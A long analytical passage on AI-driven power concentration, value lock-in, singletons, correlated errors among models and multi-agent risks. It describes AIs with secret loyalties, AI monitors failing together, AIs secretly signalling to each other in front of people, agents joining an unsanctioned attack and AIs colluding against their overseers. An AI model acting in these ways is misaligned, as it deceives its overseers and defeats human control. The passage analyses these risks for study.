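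Forethought describes several ways this might start. During a military crisis, a government might hurry to buy robot soldiers trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first when the two conflict. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors until it reached the systems that control weapons. Or a few officials might reserve for themselves an AI with superhuman skill at cyberattacks and strategy. They wouldn't need to control a whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

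Better alignment would not remove this danger. An AI that did exactly what its operator wanted would be directly aligned in Korinek and Balwit's sense, but it would also do whatever a malicious operator wanted. The danger exists even with several AI projects, although Forethought considers it much higher with only one.

The argument assumes that AI will become far more capable than anything that existed in 2025 and that institutions will let it take over their most sensitive work. Forethought expects strong pressure for military and government systems to follow the law. It still worries that leaders will use their authority to push for systems loyal to themselves, and that developers will struggle to specify how military and government systems should behave. Competition between states could also lead them to adopt AI hastily.

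Power might also concentrate without a coup. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar, says Hadshar thinks elections could continue but stop mattering. Hadshar points out that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed. If AI systems carry out an unlawful order within a day and keep building on the result, a court that rules on the order six months later can do little. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that a small group with a huge AI workforce might make existing institutions obsolete just by becoming enormously rich.

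Parts of the AI industry are already highly concentrated. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These companies dominate different stages of production and depend on one another, so the figures aren't evidence that one company controls the industry. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 as a sign that there is no predictable balance between AI firms and the American state.

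*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone does not establish that a catastrophe will follow. Anyone who predicts one also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most problematic when people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change providers or have the decision reviewed. Those conditions suggest where the means of correction might fail.

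Having several suppliers guarantees at most one of those protections. If ten insurers all use AI to refuse claims and none allows an appeal, a patient can switch insurers but still can't contest a refusal. A single public insurer with an independent appeals court might treat her better, as long as the insurer couldn't abolish the court.

### Values that nobody can replace

Lock-in is a state in which values or rulers can no longer be replaced. It would be dangerous even under a ruler who never abused power, because sincere people can be wrong about what is good. If a well-meaning government in a slave-owning society had locked in its moral beliefs, slavery might still exist.

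Until now, every generation has died and left its successors free to reconsider its decisions. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* describes how this could change. Rulers might live indefinitely, or a society might give AGI, which would not age or retire, the job of interpreting and enforcing its constitution. The essay compares the AGI to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, ask them what they meant, and treat their answers as decisive.

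Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that several such mechanisms could arrive in quick succession. Its author thinks there is more than a one in three chance that AI will begin to dramatically accelerate its own development within ten years. The essay also considers space settlement, where whoever received the first star systems would strongly influence who eventually held the rest. One reader asked whether values would persist if several immortal institutions disagreed. Rivalry might prevent any of them from imposing its values everywhere, but each could still preserve its own values forever within its own territory, so lock-in can occur even in a world of many goals.

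Values can also lock in without a ruler imposing them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population in which people shape one another's norms, and AI systems both learn from people and influence them. An AI that advises people based on what it has learned about their values, then learns from them again, may reinforce its own earlier advice. In the model, lock-in becomes a larger risk when the population creates its norms jointly. Values that lock in among very well-connected people also spread disproportionately to everyone else. The model shows that this process is possible, but it doesn't measure how strongly AI systems influence actual people.

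Protecting people from this kind of influence can make lock-in worse. Hibbard's design judges outcomes at one time by the values people hold at another, so the AI gains nothing by making people easier to satisfy. But if the AI relied on values from the distant past, it would hold people to views they had since rejected. Hibbard therefore wants the system to adapt as humanity changes, which requires it to tell whether people changed their minds on their own or were manipulated.

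Whether lock-in would be harmful on balance depends on how likely values are to improve if people leave them open. Suppose a society that holds a mistaken value has a 10 per cent chance per generation of correcting it, and a society that holds the right one has a 2 per cent chance of losing it. Over a very long time, the right value will prevail for

0.10/(0.10 + 0.02) ≈ 83 per cent

of generations. Freezing today's value would do better only if people could be more than 83 per cent sure that it was right. If good values were as easy to lose as bad ones are to correct, 50 per cent would be enough. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a defender of lock-in has to be either very confident about present values or pessimistic about moral progress. The calculation also assumes that the society survives.

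### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Survival is the main reason to want a singleton. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve some coordination problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. Arms races are costly even when they never lead to war, and with sufficiently powerful weapons they could end in extinction. A race to colonise space could consume resources that a more patient civilisation would have used better. Evolution could also favour kinds of life that nobody would choose, unless some authority changed which traits succeeded.

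Bostrom even presents a singleton as a defence against abuse. One state or person might gain a decisive technological lead, for example by developing superintelligence, and use it against everyone else. In his view, the best protection may be to establish a legitimate world authority first, which could also distribute the technology's benefits more fairly.

He sets this against the danger of putting "all the eggs" in one basket. When a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, its rivals may overtake it, its citizens may leave, foreign technology may reach it, and its neighbours' success may inspire reformers. A bad singleton would have no neighbours, and it might last for ever if surveillance became good enough to stop every internal challenge.

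Which of these risks is greater depends on the time span. Suppose rival powers have a 1 per cent chance per decade of destroying civilisation. The chance that they do so is then about 10 per cent within a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and about 63 per cent within a thousand years (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Suppose also that a singleton would end this risk but has a 20 per cent chance of turning out permanently bad. If both outcomes are equally terrible, rivalry is safer over periods shorter than about 220 years, and the singleton is safer over longer ones. The comparison would change if treaties could reduce the risk of war without a singleton, or if trying to create one started a war. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force in a world with several strong powers could be harmful, but adds that trying to prevent one could be too.

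### Which features of a singleton do the harm

Some of the features that make a singleton dangerous are necessary for the benefits Bostrom describes, but others are not.

| Feature | Harm it makes possible | Needed to end arms races? |
|---|---|---|
| It can stop any rival from arming | It can also crush its critics | Yes |
| Nobody lives beyond its reach | Victims can't flee and no neighbour can intervene | Yes, if dangerous weapons could come from anywhere |
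| A few people give the orders | They use it for themselves | No |
| Nobody can revise its aims | Mistaken values persist | No |
| It runs on copies of one system | One fault disables everything | No |

A democratic world republic could be a singleton even if its voters replaced the government every four years, because Bostrom's definition concerns how much power the republic has, not how long any one government lasts. He also imagines a superintelligence that enforces a few background conditions, such as security, and leaves everything else alone. Such an authority could ban certain weapons without deciding how anyone should live. Most of the harm in the abuse and lock-in scenarios comes from unaccountable control and from aims that nobody can revise, and a singleton doesn't have to have either.

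Nobody can make the power of enforcement itself harmless, however, because an authority strong enough to disarm every state would also be strong enough to exceed its mandate, and no outside force could stop it. Internal safeguards would have to restrain it, as rivals, neighbours and emigration restrain states now. Forethought recommends that national governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and ensure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup. The same measures could help restrain a global authority. Hibbard recommends making the design and management of powerful AI open to the public.

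Safeguards against abuse can conflict with safeguards against lock-in. An AI that enforced a constitution to the letter could stop a would-be dictator from rewriting the law, but it could also stop later generations from correcting an injustice that the drafters overlooked. Making amendments easier would help both the reformers and the dictator. Existing constitutions compromise through measures such as requiring large majorities and delays between votes, and there is no obvious reason why better technology would make such compromises unnecessary.

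### One fault in every field

Accountable rulers and sound values would not protect a world whose AI systems all shared a weakness. A monoculture is widespread reliance on the same or very similar systems, which therefore fail together. The term comes from farming, which also provides one of the best-documented examples.

In 1970, about 85 per cent of the corn in the United States carried genetic material called Texas cytoplasm. It prevented the plants from producing fertile pollen, so seed companies didn't have to pay for the tassels to be removed by hand when they bred hybrids. It also made the plants highly vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of that year's crop, worth roughly a billion dollars. Companies sold many different hybrids, but a farmer who bought from several companies would usually have planted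 corn with the same vulnerability in every field. The industry recovered within a few years because seed without Texas cytoplasm still existed.

Shared faults matter in AI when people use one system to check another. Suppose three AI checkers review each action a powerful agent proposes, and any of them can stop it. Each checker wrongly approves 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their errors are independent, all three approve a harmful action only

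0.1³ = 0.1 per cent

of the time. Now suppose the checkers have so much in common that in 80 per cent of cases they effectively make a single judgement between them, and judge independently in the rest. The chance that a harmful action gets past all three is then

0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1³ ≈ 8 per cent.

The danger has grown eightyfold, but each checker is still right 90 per cent of the time, so testing them separately would reveal nothing unusual. Adding more checkers of the same kind could never bring the figure below 8 per cent. Replacing one of the three with an independent checker would help a great deal, even if it missed 20 per cent of harmful actions. All three would then fail together in only (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1²) × 0.2 ≈ 1.6 per cent of cases.

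### How often models make the same mistake

Real models share mistakes more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where questions usually had more options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

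Models tended to make the same mistakes when they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also tended to share mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for those similarities. In one case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A buyer who used both for safety might have gained little protection from the second model, like the farmer with several brands of corn.

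Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are much more tempting than others. Even students who had never met would choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Mistakes in the answer key could also increase agreement, since good models would give the same correct answer and both be marked wrong. This might explain part of the extra agreement among accurate models.

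Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that when one model graded others, it overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. In their simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from those available, about 20 per cent got none. Some agreement was appropriate because the firms were all filling the same job, but an applicant whom the models misjudged would have had few other chances of an interview.

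In another test, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 questions about real events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82, while Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of individual people. He concludes that the three are practically "a single oracle with noise". Some models may have learned the answers in training, but leaving out the questions where this seemed likely hardly changed the result.

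These correlations look much like those of the three checkers, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, but they are harder to interpret. Spiro calculates an error by subtracting the outcome, 1 or 0, from the forecast, so any two forecasters share the part of the error that comes from the outcome. Suppose an event is as likely to happen as not, and two people independently pick random forecasts around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.04. Their errors therefore have a correlation of

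0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86,

even though their forecasts have nothing to do with each other. A high correlation may thus partly reflect events that were hard to predict. The figures for people also come from other research, not from the same questions. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models leaned the same way, overestimating the chance that events would happen by an average of between 7 and 14 percentage points.

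Spiro found no clear sign that these biases had spread to people. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's release, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but movement towards the truth explained this shift. The study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, with far smaller errors than the models, so other users may be more easily influenced.

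### The dispute over the "hivemind"

Many requests have no correct answer, which makes similarity between models harder to judge. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. For the 25 models they discuss in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases in their advertisements for phone cases.

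In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this software will rate two answers to the same request as similar even when their ideas differ. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang's team had treated as a sign of convergence. The original answers exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. They also found that models reliably gave more varied answers when the prompt asked for variety. They conclude that the published evidence does not establish a hivemind, but they don't claim to have disproved one.

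Jiang and colleagues reported two main groups of metaphors, in which time was a river or a weaver. When Schaeffer's team reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models, they found rivers in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but the answers were still highly concentrated.

The original study did not measure how similar people's answers would be. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 23 open-weight models and 390 requests in 13 languages. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people to the same requests. The models were more alike than the people in every language except Basque. This is good evidence of a real difference, although there were only about three human answers per request and the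 models' answers were roughly four times as long. The researchers showed that length didn't explain why each model repeated itself, but they did not run the same check on the comparison between models.

*The One-Word Census* counts exact matches instead of using similarity scores. When it asked models to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity", and when it asked for a tree, 95 per cent were "oak". It also compared models with people in 20 categories and found the models' answers more concentrated in 18. So models converge more than people on at least some questions, though the size of the effect in longer writing is still disputed.

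### Alike in answers but not in goals

None of these studies shows that models have the same goals. Answering "oak" is almost no evidence of which outcomes a model would choose in a conflict, and a forecasting error doesn't show what a model would try to bring about. For example, two rival investment funds might use models that overestimate the same company's prospects. Both would pay too much for its shares, even though each hoped to profit at the other's expense.

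The similarity also has a likely cause unrelated to goals, which is the text that models are first trained on. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) studied a Llama model that had learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. They trained it on about a thousand ordinary exchanges, 30 of which showed the format of a metaphor without mentioning time or the other topics they planned to test. The model soon developed favourite comparisons for most of those topics, which suggests that it had already absorbed them from its original training text. After a single example that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. It adopted such odd comparisons only after five to seven repetitions.

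Similar behaviour can also hide different goals, as with the two forest agents. A model with the secret loyalty that Forethought describes would answer like any other model until it had a chance to help its real master.

Agents with opposed goals can still make the same mistakes if they have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose a manufacturer, its customer and a regulator each use an AI agent to inspect a new aircraft part. If all three agents learned engineering from the same texts, and those texts don't mention a certain kind of crack, a part with that crack could pass all three inspections.

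## Whether a world of many goals is safer

A world of many goals is not necessarily safe just because a single dominant objective is dangerous. Agents that could stop one another may have no reason to do so, or may agree to do harm together. People who prefer many goals therefore have to explain what would keep such a world peaceful and whom that peace would protect.

### Decentralised cooperation

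Richard Sutton, the reinforcement learning pioneer, is one of the most optimistic of them. He advocates "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. He presents this as sturdier than a common purpose, Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports. He compares it to coral reefs and jungles, where many forces compete and none completely dominates, and to the world's nations, none of which rules all the others. In BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025), he argues that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control.

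In *The future of AI*, Sutton says the politics of AI parallels the politics of people, and both should avoid central control based on fear. He therefore objects to calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he told an audience in Singapore that people who grow up where cooperation is irrational will not cooperate. He would rather change the world AIs live in than change the AIs.

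On this view, safety depends more on an agent's surroundings than on its goals. A shopkeeper who is willing to cheat still gives the right change if customers count it and can shop elsewhere. But Sutton admits that humans are often bad at cooperating, and he does not want every machine to be free to have its own goals. For example, Rifat reports that Sutton makes an exception for self-driving vehicles.

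### AIs that report one another

David Brin, a science-fiction writer who trained as a physicist, sets out a more detailed plan in his 2023 WIRED essay *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He proposes that AIs should become separate individuals of "relatively equal competitive strength" and compete for rewards by exposing one another's misconduct. He argues that human regulators will be too slow to follow what advanced AIs do, but other AIs might keep up. Brin thinks most people instead imagine one of three futures: a few companies and governments own all the AIs, which he compares to feudalism; AIs copy themselves everywhere and cause chaos; or AIs merge into one despotic machine.

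An AI can be held responsible only if others can tell which AI it is. Brin wants every highly capable AI to keep a small identifying program, which he calls a soul kernel, on one piece of hardware. The AI could do most of its work elsewhere, but customers and rivals could query the kernel to confirm the AI's identity. They would refuse to do business with any AI that failed the check. A less capable AI would need a registered one to vouch for it. An AI that exposed wrongdoing might receive extra memory or processing power.

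The precedent is the way people already restrain one another. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) cites the rivalry between lawyers, businesses and scientists, which he calls the only method that ever tamed human predators. In *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'*, Brin (2026) adds that the method needs selective reproduction, presumably so that AIs with good records leave more successors. At the end of his WIRED essay, he admitted that he did not know whether the plan would work.

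Sutton and Brin both assume that agents are roughly equal in power, gain more by trading than by taking, and can detect and punish harm. Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a book chapter from a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, uses similar assumptions to argue that people need not worry about AIs' goals as long as all dealings are voluntary. But each assumption could hold among AIs without holding between AIs and humans, who may become much weaker than the AIs around them.

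### Equality among the strong

A balance of power among AIs would not make people as powerful as the AIs. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves partly by dividing up Poland, until none of it was left in 1795. Many weak states have survived, but usually because a strong neighbour wanted them to or because conquest would have done the conqueror more harm than good. Humans would need similar protection from more powerful AIs.

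Equality among the AIs would also be hard to maintain, and Brin's rewards could undermine it. Suppose ten AIs start with 1 unit of computing power each. One is so good at exposing the others that its rewards increase its computing power by 10 per cent a round, while the others stay the same. After 24 rounds it has

1.1²⁴ ≈ 9.8 units,

which is more than the other nine have together. An upper limit on size would prevent this if somebody could enforce it. Foresight Institute warns that voluntary dealing can break down once the rest of the world is not much bigger than its largest member.

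In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described one obstacle to such growth. An AI might send out copies of itself to learn new things and then take their knowledge back into its own mind, but that knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that would take the AI over. This risk could discourage an AI from absorbing its rivals, but the AI could still dominate them without absorbing them.

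Other parts of the same interview undermine the idea that a balance would protect humans. Sutton told Patel that succession to AI or to technologically enhanced humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no authority speaks for all humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and build it beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. If he is right, humans could end up with little power even if no single AI dominates.

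Sutton is comfortable with this prospect because people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them. Patel objected that kinship does not guarantee good conduct, since the Nazis were human too. Sutton replied, in part, that he thinks the world is in a pretty bad state at present, which makes him more open to change. His case for decentralisation therefore allows for outcomes that people who want to keep humans in charge would consider a failure.

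### What weaker people could sell

People might be safe without being powerful if AIs found them useful. Foresight Institute appeals to comparative advantage, the economic principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specialising and trading. Suppose an AI can produce either 100 designs or 100 meals in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 10 meals. The AI gives up one design for each meal it makes, but the person gives up only a tenth of a design. If she trades the AI 10 meals for 5 designs, she gets five times as many designs as she could have made in an hour. The AI also gains, because it would have had to give up 10 designs to make the meals itself.

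The principle shows that both of them gain from trade, but not that she can live on what she earns. The AI will never give more than 10 designs for 10 meals. Suppose the land and energy that support her for an hour could instead run another AI that makes 20 designs. AIs would then bid up to 20 designs for that land and energy, and she could not match that from her wages, even if nobody stole anything.

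She would do much better if she owned the land and energy, because the AIs' bids would make her rich. But an AI that could seize the land and energy would gain 20 designs an hour and lose only the 5 it had been gaining from trade, so her safety would depend on whether someone enforced her property rights. Being useful is a poor substitute for such rights, as the treatment of farm animals shows. The Foresight Institute itself blames people's atrocities against animals on the lack of any arrangement that makes dealings between species voluntary.

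### Whether anyone would report harm to humans

Brin's watchful rivals might detect most crimes and still protect only one another. Suppose an AI can gain 10 by harming someone. If others catch it, it forfeits that gain and loses a further 50. If *p* is the chance that they catch it, the crime pays only when

(1 − *p*) × 10 > *p* × 50,

or when *p* is less than one in six. Now suppose the AI's rivals notice half of all crimes. If they report every crime against another AI that they notice, *p* is 50 per cent, and AIs are safe. If they report only a fifth of the crimes against humans that they notice, *p* is 10 per cent, and harming humans pays.

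Rewards would give AIs a reason to report crimes against humans, and people could provide those rewards for as long as they controlled the supply of computing power. But Brin wants accountability to continue after companies and governments lose control, and by then AIs would have to provide the rewards themselves. In WIRED he suggests that they might want to keep the system because it would protect them from tyranny too. He also cites the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf's idea that AIs would have to be separate individuals before they could become citizens. These are good reasons for AIs to want rights against one another, but not clearly reasons for them to protect humans.

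The punishment, a refusal to do business, has a similar weakness. It hurts an AI that needs customers or rented computers, but an AI with its own factories and power stations could ignore it. The agents that need humans least are likely to be the most powerful, and their reputation among humans matters least to them.

### Why existing ecosystems look stable

Reefs and jungles seem to show that competing forces settle into a balance, but people can visit only the ones that survived. Suppose 1,000 new ecosystems form. Fifty are stable, while each of the other 950 has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing every year. After a century, the expected number of unstable ones still standing is

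950 × 0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03.

If 95 per cent of a thousand ecosystems collapsed, a visitor would see only the fifty or so stable ones that remained, and might conclude that ecosystems nearly always reach a balance. The same bias affects any lesson drawn from old companies and long-lived democracies, because most of those that failed have disappeared.

A system can also survive the loss of many of its members. After the brown tree snake reached Guam in the mid-twentieth century, most of the island's native forest birds died out. Lake Victoria lost many of its native cichlid fish after people introduced the Nile perch. Both places still have ecosystems, so asking only whether a balance returned would overlook these losses.

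In WIRED, Brin himself compares generative AI to an invasive species spreading into an ecosystem with no defences against it. If the comparison is right, Guam in the year the snake arrived is a better guide to the near future than a mature jungle. But Guam is an extreme case, since many introduced species do little damage. People, unlike Guam's birds, can also organise a response by changing their laws and habits.

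At the 2023 panel that Rifat describes, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued that history contains virtually no instances of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. But people hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries of settling New Zealand. Agüera y Arcas may have meant only deliberate extermination, and the hunters probably did not intend to wipe out the moa, but they did so through carelessness.

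Human societies may be a poor guide for another reason. People have to cooperate because one person can do very little alone, while an AI with enough computers could run thousands of copies of itself and do every job without partners. If attack is also easier than defence, an agent or its owner has a reason to strike before a rival does. Foresight Institute's chapter calls this first-strike instability and treats it as a reason to keep power dispersed. It could start a war even if a takeover were impossible, provided enough people believed one could succeed. But dispersal reduces the danger only if it makes that belief less plausible, and it also increases the number of actors who might start a war.

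Foresight Institute quotes a more hopeful view from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who expects large numbers of AIs to stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people restrain the malicious few. Whether that would be enough depends on how good the defence is. Suppose 100 owners of powerful AIs each have a 0.2 per cent chance per year of attempting a catastrophic attack. If nobody can stop an attack, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

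1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

If the other owners can stop 90 per cent of attacks, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. A single owner with the same 0.2 per cent chance would be safer, even with nobody to stop it. The hundred owners become equally safe only when they stop 99 per cent of attacks. This comparison assumes that supreme power would not make the single owner more dangerous. Hibbard, who fears the temptation of absolute power, would dispute that.

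### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

AI agents can do harm through the way they interact, even if nobody designed them for an attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a study for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides these failures into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, so that at least one of them could have done better without making another worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete.

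To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond's team trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to make way in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for versions without this training. Both specialised models had the same goal of letting the vehicle through, so the danger came from having several agents rather than several goals.

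The researchers deliberately gave the drivers incompatible habits, so the experiment shows how such a failure happens but not how common it is. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating, except where they have to react in a fraction of a second.

Better communication will not necessarily end conflict. Suppose five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each takes 10 tonnes, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If one agent takes 15 instead, it gains 5 tonnes, but the fish grow back to only 90. All five agents share the 10-tonne loss, so the greedy agent bears only 2 tonnes of it. But if every agent reasons this way and takes 15, the fish grow back to only 50 tonnes, and each agent loses 10 tonnes after gaining 5.

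Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on problems like this in 2024, as Hammond and colleagues report. The models had to share a fishing lake, divide a common pasture and limit industrial pollution. The best model kept the resource from collapsing only 54 per cent of the time. Much more capable models have appeared since, and they may be better at noticing when a resource is about to run out. But Hammond and colleagues point out that greater ability could also make conflict worse, because the incentive to take more remains and a more capable agent can act on it more effectively. For instance, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user choose later. This would help the user but make it harder for everyone else to find a table, and aligning the assistant better with its user would not solve that problem.

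Collusion would threaten Brin's proposal most directly, because watchdogs that cooperate with the agents they watch are useless. Foresight Institute describes an experiment by Christian Schroeder de Witt and colleagues. They gave an AI bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose, but allowed it to discuss the weather. When someone asked whether to invest in Microsoft, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. People found this cryptic, but a second AI worked out the warning and used it to suggest an investment decision. The experiment shows that AIs can communicate secretly in front of people, although one example doesn't show how often they would do so unprompted.

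A reward for informers does not always break up a conspiracy. Suppose two AIs run a fraud that earns each of them 5 a month, and there is a 10 per cent chance each month that it will end for some outside reason. If each is sure that the other will never talk, keeping quiet is worth an expected

5/(1 − 0.9) = 50

to each of them, so a reward of 20 tempts neither. Now suppose each thinks there is also a 20 per cent chance every month that the other will talk. The chance that the fraud lasts another month falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and keeping quiet is worth only 5/(1 − 0.72) ≈ 18. Both would now prefer the reward.

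Brin's proposal therefore works best among agents that distrust one another. AIs that can read one another's code may trust one another more easily than people do. Foresight Institute hopes this will make new kinds of beneficial agreement possible, but warns that it could also let AIs cooperate better than humans can. The AIs running two rival armies might agree to stop obeying their governments, even if they shared no other aim.

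*The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power, Researcher Warns* (Burg and Jekielek, 2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an unsanctioned attack on another company in July 2026. The incident is strong evidence that a large number of agents is not a safeguard in itself, but it does not test rivalry between separately owned AIs, because all the agents belonged to one developer.

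Hammond and colleagues catalogue the risks of having many agents and acknowledge that they almost entirely neglect the benefits, such as greater robustness and wider access to AI. Their catalogue is therefore not enough to determine whether a world of many agents is safer than a world with one.

### Losing influence without an attack

People could also lose control without any agent attacking them, dominating the others or breaking a law. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and obedience. AI could gradually remove that dependence, without any of the coups that Forethought describes, and institutions would then be under less pressure to do what people want.

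Suppose a state gets 70 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. It has a financial reason to keep its workers healthy and educated. If AI cuts total wages by 90 per cent and taxes on AI companies make up the difference, only 7 per cent of its revenue will come from wages. The government could then neglect schools and hospitals without losing much revenue, but it would risk losing most of its revenue if it offended the companies.

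This outcome is not certain. Norway earns a lot from oil and still looks after its citizens well, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. But Norway needs its citizens to work as officials, police officers and soldiers, and a state that used AI for those jobs would not need them even for that.

In response to worries of this kind, Sutton told Patel that most people already have little influence over what happens, including who controls nuclear weapons. This is true of most individuals, but people have more influence when they act together. A general strike can bring a country to a halt because the country needs its workers, and it would lose that power if the workers were no longer needed.

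Sutton also wants any change to be voluntary. But gradual disempowerment could consist entirely of voluntary decisions. For example, a company might let an AI set its prices because its rivals have, and later let the AI choose suppliers and managers. A voter might ask an AI which party to support. Each decision may benefit the person who makes it, but together such decisions could lead to humans no longer running the economy, without anyone having decided that they should stop.

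A variety of goals offers little protection from this process. Competition between owners may even speed it up because, as Gwern argues, waiting for human approval slows a company down. A single democratic authority could require every company to keep people in charge, whereas many independent powers would first have to agree to do so. In this respect, a world with one highest authority could be safer, provided that the authority still depended on its citizens.

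### Common rules for different goals

Some researchers want agents to keep their different goals but obey the same rules. In the interview with Patel, Sutton asked whether there were any values that everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but suggested that people could teach AIs to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, as parents teach children without choosing their careers. Agents that shared these two rules could still have very different goals.

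Tomašev and colleagues, who developed the patchwork AGI hypothesis, propose building the rules into the markets where agents trade with one another. These markets would be partly or wholly separate from the rest of the economy, so that a failure inside one could not easily spread. Agents would have lasting identities and reputations, auditors could examine records of their transactions, and human overseers could intervene when something went wrong. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, could halt trading before people had time to react.

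Such a market could also protect things that no agent has as its goal. If every agent had to pay for the pollution it caused, even an agent that wanted only to make cement would have a reason to keep the air clean. The rule-makers would not have to know what the agent valued, but they would have to notice the pollution and set a high enough price. A harm that nobody had thought of would go unpriced.

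Reputation deters cheating only if a bad one is hard to escape. Suppose an agent can gain 30 by cheating a customer, and future business under its present name is worth 100. If it would lose that business by cheating, it does better by staying honest. But if it can recover the business by registering under a new name at a cost of 10, cheating leaves it 20 better off. This is why Brin wants an AI's identity tied to a piece of hardware, and why Tomašev and colleagues also treat lasting identity as a basic requirement. The penalty must also fall on whoever controls the agent, who could otherwise discard each disgraced agent and start another.

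Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind defended shared rules more generally in 2025. They treat lasting disagreement as normal and reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they talked for long enough. In their view, an AI should follow the norms of the setting where it works, communities should be able to adapt it, its norms should change over time, and several overlapping authorities should govern it. For example, an AI moderator might allow swearing on a comedy forum and forbid it on a site for schoolchildren, without anyone having to decide whether swearing is wrong.

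This approach suits disagreements whose effects stay within each community. It is less useful when one community endangers another, for example by allowing research on a dangerous virus that could spread across its borders. The neighbours then need a rule that binds even those who reject it, and someone to enforce it.

### Who enforces the rules

An enforcer strong enough to control every agent might become the dominant power that the rules were supposed to prevent. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a highest authority that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Whether the enforcer would be one depends on its reach and on whether the other agents could resist it.

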